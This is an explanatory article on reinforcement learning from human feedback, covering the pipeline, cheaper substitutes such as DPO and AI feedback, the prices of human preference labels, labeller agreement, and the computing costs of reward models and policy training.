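# Can cheaper methods replace reinforcement learning from human feedback in open-ended domains, and what do preference labels cost?

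## How RLHF works and which parts of it cost money

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats it as one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on web text, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

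RLHF matters most in open-ended domains such as advice, writing and conversation, where no program or answer key can mark an answer right or wrong. It relies on human judgements instead. Collecting those judgements costs money, and so does using them to improve the model. Researchers have proposed cheaper substitutes for nearly every part of this process, and it is easy to lose track of which part each one replaces.

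### A request with no answer key

Suppose someone gives a model this prompt: "My brother and I stopped speaking after our father's funeral three years ago. I want to write to him. What should I say?" One response might be a four-sentence draft letter that mentions the funeral and asks for nothing. Another might be a page of advice under headings, with tips on avoiding blame and choosing a neutral place to meet. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final number with a stored answer, and developers train directly on the result. There is no stored answer for the letter, so a program can't tell which response would help.

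Open-ended requests are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. Contractors sorted the prompts that customers had sent, and about 57 per cent were open-ended generation or brainstorming. About 18 per cent were classification or question answering, which automatic metrics measure best.

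A developer could pay people to write ideal responses, but a good letter to an estranged brother takes skill and time to write, and there are many good letters, so any single one is a narrow training target. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, say that tone, politeness and creativity are similarly hard to capture in one correct response. The developer could instead ask people to rate responses out of seven, but each labeller would have to apply the scale consistently across thousands of unrelated prompts, and one may give a five where another gives a six.

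Choosing between two letters on the screen takes much less work than writing one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book's web edition, Lambert says one of the core intuitions for why the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, for both people and models. The judgement of which response is better is called a preference label. It carries little information. If both letters are poor, the label records only that one was less poor than the other. Some labellers also rate how strong their preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced the rating to a win or loss before training.

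### The pipeline, step by step

A model trained only on web text tends to continue a prompt and does not reliably answer it. Given the prompt about the brother, it might write another paragraph of the same message. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on example responses written by people. The model learns to predict these responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Afterwards, it responds in the form of an answer.

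The developer next samples several responses to each prompt from this fine-tuned model and shows them to a labeller, who ranks them or picks one. Models respond differently, and Lambert reports that labels on responses from the model in training, or a close relative of it, work better than labels on a pool of other models' output. Labels therefore become less useful as the model changes, and the developer may have to pay for new ones.

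Then comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, with the layer that predicts the next token swapped for one that outputs a score. But no labeller ever supplied a score, only choices. Something has to connect the two, and the usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

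$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability, *P*, that a person prefers response *y_w* (the winner) to response *y_l* (the loser), given the prompt *x*. On the right, *r(x, y_w)* and *r(x, y_l)* are the rewards of the winner and the loser. The logistic function, σ (sigma), turns any number *z* into a probability between 0 and 1, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. If the short letter has a reward of 2 and the page of advice a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that people choose the letter 73 per cent of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95 per cent, and a gap of zero gives 50 per cent.

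Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For each pair the training loss is −log σ(*r(x, y_w)* − *r(x, y_l)*). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower, so the wrong ordering produces a stronger correction. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, adding ten to every reward changes nothing. This is why, as Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can identify differences in reward but never its absolute level. The formula also fits a single reward scale to all labellers. If half of them prefer the short letter and half prefer the page of advice, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as if nobody had a preference.

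In the last step the developer trains the language model against these scores. The model in training is now the policy, which means a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting point, normally the fine-tuned model, serves as the reference model. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

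The goal is to find the policy π (pi) that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible on average. The first 𝔼, for expectation, averages over prompts *x* from a collection ρ (rho). The second averages over responses *y* that the policy produces for that prompt, and *r(x, y)* is the reward model's score for each. From this average the formula subtracts β (beta), a number the developer sets, times *D*_KL, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref. The divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes each response than the reference model does.

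The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. Without it, the policy can learn to produce odd responses that score well but help nobody, which is called overoptimisation. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If training has made a particular letter 100 times likelier, the logarithm is 4.6 and the deduction is about 0.09. That is small, since a reward gap of 0.09 on the Bradley-Terry scale moves the probability of being preferred from 50 to roughly 52 per cent. But the ratios for single tokens multiply, so the deduction can be much larger for a letter of several hundred tokens.

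Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, uses an extra network to estimate how much better or worse each token was than expected, and adjusts the policy's probabilities accordingly, with a limit on the size of each change. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works without the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

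### InstructGPT's three datasets

To train InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI started from GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and built a separate set of prompts for each training stage.

| Stage | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | Human work on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 from labellers, 1,430 from customers | A written response |
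| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 from labellers, 26,584 from customers | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | All from customers | None |

The first row slightly overstates how much labellers wrote, because OpenAI built several training examples from some of their instructions. The second row understates the number of comparisons. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 rankings give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before ties are removed. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent opinions, however. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they had to process each prompt's pairs together.

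The last row covers the reinforcement learning stage, which ran for 256,000 episodes. Each episode consisted of a prompt, a response and a score, with about eight responses to every prompt. The reward model scored the responses, and no person read them. It was roughly as good a judge as another labeller would have been, since it predicted the choices of the labellers whose data it was trained on 72 per cent of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. For people whose labels it had not seen, its accuracy fell to just under 70 per cent.

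Later recipes are larger and have more stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs, followed by a small stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training. The InstructGPT steps are still recognisable in these later recipes, and those steps are the parts that cheaper methods are meant to replace.

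### Where the money goes

The labels are the most visible expense, and the next section covers their price. To save money, OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons judged by only one contractor each, although labels from several people would have shown where they disagree.

The reward model is a second network that developers have to train, test and keep running during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. A larger one might have predicted better, but its training was unstable and it would have raised computing costs considerably.

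Sampling also takes computing. Supervised fine-tuning learns from existing text, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate new responses throughout training and score them before each update. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second) and reinforcement learning took 60. Training the original GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Reinforcement learning therefore used about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2 per cent of what the original model needed. Figures for a final run leave out failed attempts, however, and Lambert estimates that developing a modern recipe takes 10 to 100 times the computing of the last few runs.

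Staff and upkeep costs are the hardest to see from outside. OpenAI screened and trained its contractors, wrote detailed instructions for them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A team that buys labels from a vendor has to negotiate the contract, agree on the instructions, keep a current version of the model available to labellers, and check the weekly deliveries. Lambert describes a typical delivery period of six weeks, with the first weeks spent largely on calibration. Labels become less useful as the model changes, so the team may have to repeat all of this work for the next version.

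### A cheaper algorithm or a cheaper label

A developer can try to reduce these expenses by finding a cheaper way to train on a given set of judgements or a cheaper source of judgements. Claims to have replaced RLHF often concern only one of the two.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, is cheaper because it needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with a loss that favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Someone still has to read both responses and choose between them, and that person's fee is the same as before.

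AI feedback is cheaper than human labelling. A language model reads the two responses in place of a person and picks one. If the developer then fits a reward model and runs PPO as OpenAI did, AI feedback removes the cost of human labelling and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

Developers can make both changes at once, which makes their separate effects easy to confuse. The models that made DPO's reputation in late 2023, beginning with Zephyr-Beta, relied on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model had supplied the judgements. Their developers therefore avoided both reinforcement learning and human labellers. The success of such a model is evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't show how much quality each change sacrificed on its own. Measuring that requires an experiment that holds the labels fixed while varying the algorithm, or the reverse. If DPO matches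 PPO on the same human labels, that result doesn't show whether a language model could have supplied the labels.

### How to tell whether a substitute works

Open-ended tasks have no answer key for training or testing, so models are evaluated by comparing their responses. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. A win rate of 50 per cent means the two models are tied.

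In OpenAI's tests, human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size on 85 per cent of prompts, give or take 3 points. The figure fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 got a carefully chosen prompt with a few worked examples. InstructGPT was the same in both comparisons, so a win rate depends partly on the opponent. Many of the judges had also supplied the training labels, which could have affected the result, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with contractors who had not. These contractors' preferences were much the same.

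Human evaluation is slow, so most research papers use a language model as the judge instead. In AlpacaEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, the judge compares a model's responses with a baseline model's on a fixed set of prompts. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder prompts drawn from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models.

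These benchmarks are cheap enough to run after every experiment, but their scores are easy to inflate. Longer responses tend to win, and AlpacaEval's developers eventually added a statistical correction for length. Lambert harshly criticizes results from this period and cites a 2024 paper in which a model with 7 billion parameters beat versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, though no model of that size could then match GPT-4 across a broad set of tests. The scores are also noisy. In repeated runs of the same models, AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, among the highest of 14 benchmarks that Olmo 3's developers tracked, so a lead of a point or two between training methods may mean very little.

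AI feedback can also make benchmark results harder to interpret. If one language model supplies the training labels and the same model, or a closely related one, judges the benchmark, a high win rate may only mean that the policy has learned that model's preferences. Checking whether people share those preferences requires human raters, who must also be paid.

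## What human preference labels cost

In 2026, developers pay from about $1 to more than $10 for one human preference label. Firm figures are scarce, and the evidence on price comes mainly from one published estimate, Lambert's account of buying labels, job advertisements, and one supplier's financial documents, which reached the press. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 no open-model developer has released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods.

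### Price per comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a human preference label costs $0.67, compared with $0.06 for a label from GPT-4. The human figure is based on the 2023 prices of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of classification work, with 50 words to a unit. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit. For each comparison in the study's summarisation task, labellers had to read a Reddit post and two summaries, which averaged 304 words in total, so the cost is (304 / 50) × $0.11 = $0.67. This leaves out the cost of training labellers and any premium for experts.

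This price is also for short texts. Judging two 500-word replies to the prompt about the estranged brother would mean reading about 1,030 words, which would cost $2.27 at the same rate.

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. He gives these as orders of magnitude and doesn't break them down by task.

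### What a contract buys

Developers usually buy labels in bulk. Lambert's example of a smaller six-week contract is worth about $500,000, which would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons at $1 to $10 each. The buyer won't be able to use them all, and Lambert expects a larger share of the early batches to be thrown out because of quality problems. If the buyer discards a fifth of all labels delivered, each remaining label costs 25% more than the contract price per label.

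The buyer hopes the data will be improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A first-time team may not see that improvement, and then has to spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of preference data probably never contributes to a final model.

Suppliers have a limited number of skilled workers, so they favour well-known customers and those with large budgets, and new customers may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win business. Some have delivered what they agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data publicly, which may be one reason outsiders can rarely check what a buyer got for its money.

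### Hourly pay

The developer pays mostly for someone's reading time, so hourly pay sets a rough floor under the price of a label. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a listing of vacancies on platforms that recruit AI trainers, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026, with typical pay from $35 to $150. The median covers doctors and programmers as well as generalists, so generalists probably earn somewhat less.

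Direct evidence on generalists is thin. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* reports a floor of $50 an hour for general contributors to one project at the recruiting platform Handshake AI, but they were building simulations of office tasks and not comparing responses. For work in English, the median rate was $12 an hour on the lowest-paying platform and $160 on the highest, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The same page gives ranges for specialists:

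| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Pay varies widely within each field, partly because platforms hire in different countries. Individual advertisements offer even higher rates. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

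### What suppliers earn, and for what

Part of the developer's money goes to the company that recruits and manages the labellers. One of the largest is Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of that story, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

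If the same split holds for preference labels, a labeller receives about $0.67 of a $1 label, which pays for 48 seconds of work at $50 an hour. At 240 words a minute, an adult would take more than four minutes to read the 1,030 words in the letter comparison. With the same wage and split, the label would cost over $5 for the reading alone, or about $19 if the labeller were a doctor paid $180 an hour. A $1 label therefore probably involves short responses, low pay or hurried reading.

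Mercor's revenue does not measure spending on preference labels, because it also covers example responses, rubrics (written criteria for grading responses), evaluation, and work on simulated environments in which models practise tasks. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about Mercor's contractors, describes a former marketing writer who joined a project where several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours. On her next project, she rated conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Neither job, as described, consisted of choosing between two responses.

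This is consistent with how Mercor describes its business. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive (Foody, 2026), discusses evaluation and training on real-world work. In July 2026 the company bought Deeptune, which designs training environments. The revenue figures show that AI developers are spending heavily on human expertise, but none of these sources gives the share spent on comparisons.

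### How often labellers agree

A label is less useful if another labeller would have chosen the other response. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73 per cent is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. *Preference Data on a Budget* (2026), a practitioner's guide from tianpan.co, advises developers to expect between 60 and 75 per cent agreement. That range is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it includes the InstructGPT figure.

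Lee and colleagues measured agreement by asking three people to rank the same responses from several models and calculating Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement on the order) to 1 (identical rankings). W was between 0.6 and 0.7 across their sessions. With three raters, that corresponds to an average rank correlation between two people of 0.4 to 0.55. They used the rankings to evaluate finished models, so the results are only indirect evidence about training labels, but raters make much the same judgement in both cases.

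Agreement between labellers isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose every pair has a better response and each labeller picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 73 per cent then corresponds to labels that are about 84 per cent accurate, and the guide's range of 60 to 75 per cent corresponds to accuracy of 72 to 85 per cent. However, if labellers share a bias, they can agree often and still be wrong. Lambert lists several known biases, including preferences for longer responses, certain formatting, flattering answers and responses that begin well.

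Some disagreement reflects taste rather than error, as when some readers want the short letter and others want the page of advice. According to the guide, perfect agreement on subjective tasks would suggest that the labellers had seen only easy cases, and disagreement on hard ones can keep a reward model from becoming overconfident. But a developer who has bought only one label per pair can't tell a mistake from a difference in taste.

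### Instructions and stale labels

Clear instructions can reduce some of this disagreement. Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities. The cost of writing them is roughly fixed, so small projects spend more per label. If writing and revising the instructions takes $50,000 of staff time, that adds $0.50 per label for 100,000 labels and $5 per label for 10,000.

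The labels also become less useful as training proceeds, because the policy's new responses look less like the ones people judged. Lee and colleagues call a reward model trained on the old comparisons "stale". A developer can train a new one on responses from the latest policy, but that takes time, and a developer who uses human labellers has to pay them again.

This is one reason developers have collected preferences in repeated rounds. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection, according to Lambert. He also warns that labels can be wasted if the team's training software isn't ready when they arrive. Human-written example responses are easier to plan for because they don't compare a particular model's outputs, so developers can collect them with less time pressure.

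A team can't always postpone the purchase. Suppliers schedule their labellers weeks or months ahead, and for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, buyers have to commit to dates well in advance. A team may realise that it should wait for a better version of its model but be unable to move the booking.

### The bill for 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants judgements on 100,000 pairs of responses. The price per label and the number of labellers per pair produce a thirtyfold range:

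| Price per label | One labeller per pair | Three labellers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $10 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

Rejected labels and retraining raise these totals. If the developer rejects a fifth of the labels, it has to buy 125,000 to keep 100,000, and the cheapest option rises to $125,000. If it then replaces half of the labels for the next version of the model, at the same rejection rate, it pays another $62,500, for a total of $187,500. The same two steps bring the most expensive option to $5.6 million.

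AI labels at less than a cent each would cost under $1,000 for the same 100,000 pairs, so research groups with small budgets seldom buy human labels, but larger companies still do. Lambert reports that the industry sees human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage, and he describes it as noisier but less biased than AI feedback.

### Information per label

Whether three labellers per pair are worth the money depends on how much each extra label adds. Information theory gives a way to estimate this. Before anyone looks at a pair, assume that either response is equally likely to be the better one. A label that is always right settles the question and supplies one bit of information. A coin toss supplies none. For a label that is right with probability *p*, the amount is:

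$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A label from a labeller who is right 75 per cent of the time carries 0.19 bits of information, compared with only 0.07 bits at 65 per cent accuracy. The drop is steep because the information depends on how far accuracy is from the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. At $1 per label, a bit costs about $5.30 at 75 per cent accuracy and about $15 at 65 per cent.

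Higher accuracy can justify expert pay. A label that is right 90 per cent of the time supplies 0.53 bits of information, 2.8 times as much as one that is right 75 per cent of the time. A lawyer earning $141 an hour also costs 2.8 times as much as someone on the $50 median. If the two work at the same speed, their labels cost the same per bit when the lawyer is right 90 per cent of the time and the other person 75 per cent. That difference in accuracy is plausible for a question about tenancy law and less so for the letter to the brother.

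Repeated labels do less well. If three people label the same pair and each is right 75 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

A majority verdict at that accuracy supplies 0.37 bits. The developer pays for three labels to get it, so each label yields about 0.12 bits, a third less than the 0.19 bits from a single label. Labeling three new pairs once each would supply 0.57 bits in total.

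Recording the vote count recovers some of the loss, because a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a split one. This raises the yield to 0.15 bits per label. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree produces the same majority verdicts with an average of 2.4 labels per pair, or 0.16 bits per label. Labeling new pairs still yields more information per label, provided that the developer has enough varied prompts, so OpenAI's decision to have only one contractor judge most of InstructGPT's comparisons makes sense.

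The calculation assumes that labellers make independent errors and are equally accurate on every pair. If all of them favour long responses, a majority vote won't correct that bias. If errors cluster on the hardest pairs, repeated labels help least on those pairs, where the developer needs them most. Repeated labels also show how much labellers disagree, a benefit the calculation leaves out, but a modest sample of repeated pairs is enough to measure this.

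It also assumes that each pair has a better response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1.1 means that people choose the higher-scoring response 75 per cent of the time, and the other 25 per cent of choices are not mistakes. The developer then needs to estimate the size of the gap as well as its direction. Repeated labels on one pair are more useful for that than the figure of 0.12 bits suggests.

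### Labels that record no settled preference

A more basic objection is that some labellers may have had no preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues this from sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. In other cases people form a view on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question or the order of the options.

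Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such responses in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared each person's scores for very similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more, on a 100-point scale, as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20 per cent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 per cent of 673 were. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help.

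They examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Most of the rest looked like careless reading. These proportions can't be generalised to all labels, because the cases were selected for inconsistency.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, including different wordings of the same request. About 71 per cent of ratings on these equivalent pairs were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent differed by more than 30. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

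Random inconsistency would mostly average out over many labellers, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half of the participants also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Part of this link may come from the scale itself, since a person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent participants changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces a better reward model.

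It is uncertain how far the argument applies to ordinary preference labels. Both analyses used scores out of 100, which people find harder to repeat than a choice between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They are concerned about value judgements, such as whether a response is politically neutral, harmful or emotionally supportive. Judging advice to someone estranged from a brother is closer to these than judging an answer about formatting a spreadsheet.

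Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that careless labelling alone doesn't explain them. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits also did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't cheaply screen such people out in advance. A more elaborate statistical model could account for the noise in weak preferences, where someone who chooses one response 75 per cent of the time has a real leaning. It works less well if some labellers' answers contain no information about values and others depend on wording that the model shouldn't learn from.

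Consistency checks also miss differences in how labellers interpret a criterion. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be perfectly consistent, but they will still disagree about the letter. Detecting this requires interviews with labellers or statistical comparisons between groups, which add to the cost.

If the argument is right, a valid label costs more than the price per label suggests. Suppose that a fifth of labels are coin tosses and the rest are right 84 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 77 per cent, and the information per label falls from 0.37 bits to 0.23. The developer loses almost two fifths of the information, rather than one fifth, because the random labels also make the good ones less informative.

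Finding and removing the random labels would raise the yield by about 30 per cent, to 0.29 bits for every label bought. On a budget of $1 million, perfect detection would therefore be worth up to about $300,000. A developer could start by showing labellers 5 per cent of the pairs a second time, which would add $50,000. That would give an estimate of how common random labels are, though it wouldn't identify every one. With the repeats included and the same fifth of labels random, each valid label would cost about $1.31 at a listed price of $1, and about $13 at $10.

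## What the reward model and reinforcement learning stage add and cost

InstructGPT's reward model scored 256,000 responses during reinforcement learning, and nobody had to read them. Once trained on a fixed set of labels, a reward model can score any number of responses, which spreads the cost of the labels over the whole run and any later runs. If a developer pays $100,000 for comparisons and uses the reward model in ten runs of 256,000 responses each, the labels cost about 4 cents per scored response.

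An ordinary reward model scores a response with a single number, which takes about as much computing as generating one token. A language model that writes an explanation before its verdict may generate hundreds of tokens. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference at more than a hundredfold for models of similar size. But developers also have to train the reward model and keep it up to date, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes, and the reinforcement learning that uses its scores requires further computing.

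### Four networks in memory

PPO normally uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network, or critic, which estimates how much reward to expect (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024, *Does RLHF Scale?*). Training updates the policy and the value network and leaves the other two frozen.

Training a network takes much more memory than running it. With common settings, a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, its gradients and the optimiser's records, and a frozen one needs 2. If all four networks have 8 billion parameters, the totals are roughly as follows:

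| Network | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (in training) | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Value network (in training) | 128 GB | none |
| Reference model (frozen) | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | 288 GB | 160 GB |

PPO therefore requires at least four 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) and GRPO at least two, before counting the memory that the responses take up. The value network accounts for nearly half of PPO's total memory, and the reward model for about 6 per cent.

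GRPO's saving seems to come with little loss of quality. Hou and colleagues compared the two algorithms with two sizes of reward model and two sample sizes, and the average scores on five tests of maths, science, coding and general knowledge differed by at most 0.3 points. But GRPO was less stable, and they had to shrink its negative rewards to stabilise it. It also moved the policy further from its starting point and made responses longer. None of the five tests was open-ended, so they don't show whether the extra length would sway a judge.

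### Sampling and computing time

GRPO needs several responses to each prompt, while PPO can work with one but often benefits from more. When Hou and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 16, most of the improvement came between 1 and 4, and they recommend 4 or 8. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality that they used without its reasoning questions, performance fell significantly at 16. Training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model also gave better results there than training with a 32-billion-parameter one, possibly because the larger model had fitted noise in the preference labels. So on open-ended tasks, sampling more responses or using a bigger reward model can make the policy worse.

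Few developers publish what each stage costs, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports it. The table converts the paper's figures into dollars at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of training, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 64 | $192 |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 1,280 | $3,840 |
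| One PPO run, 8-billion-parameter policy | 768 | $2,304 |
| The whole project | 55,000 | $165,000 |

The PPO run took twelve times as much computing as a pass of reward-model training, but it cost no more than $2,304, the price of 2,304 labels. For a model this small, a cheaper algorithm saves a couple of thousand dollars per run, while 100,000 human comparisons cost at least $100,000. The gap between computing and labeling costs is smaller for larger models. If PPO's cost rose as steeply with model size as the cost of training the reward model did, a run on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $46,000.

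Repeated experiments narrow it further. Malik and colleagues trained about 125 reward models and ran PPO 17 times. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe took thousands of experiments and evaluations to settle. He also describes a much longer run, in which the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3.1 Think for 21 days on 224 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $340,000. That run used problems with checkable answers, which allow much longer training than a reward model does.

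### Matching the reward model to the policy

Retraining a stale reward model takes new comparisons. Malik and colleagues found that instead downloading the most accurate reward model available can fail badly.

The RewardBench 2 benchmark has 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The RewardBench 2 paper also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. That policy, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO.

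| Reward model's starting point and training prompts | Number of reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, prompts matching the PPO run | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The highest-scoring reward model produced almost no improvement, while one that scored 23 points lower raised the average by 6. The remaining three reward models were deliberately poor. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but that was not enough for the highest-scoring reward model to produce much improvement.

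The Llama reward models judged the starting policy's responses well, and did better than the nine matching Tülu models when each picked the best of 16. The problem arose when PPO trained the policy to raise the scores they gave. Most of the nine tests have checkable answers, so the size of the effect on advice or fiction is uncertain. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already suggested that accuracy is a poor guide, reporting that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

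Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a good one, starting from the same model their policy started from. Each pass costs about $200 for an 8-billion-parameter model, if the developers already have the labels.

### What free data saves

A team can use published labels instead of buying its own. HelpSteer3-Preference, which Nvidia released in March 2025, has 40,476 comparisons, and its licence allows commercial use. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged the pairs, with three to five people judging each one, so the dataset represents at least 121,000 individual judgements and possibly over 200,000. At $1 to $10 each, those judgements would cost between $121,000 and $2 million.

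Wang and colleagues tested the data by training reward models on it and using them to improve Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with an algorithm that needs no value network. The reward model trained on the English data raised the model's score on Arena-Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, and its score on the creative tasks in WildBench, a set of real user requests, from 55.5 to 65.0. An older reward model, trained on the previous HelpSteer dataset, raised the scores to 80.7 and 63.6, which means much of the improvement was already available for free.

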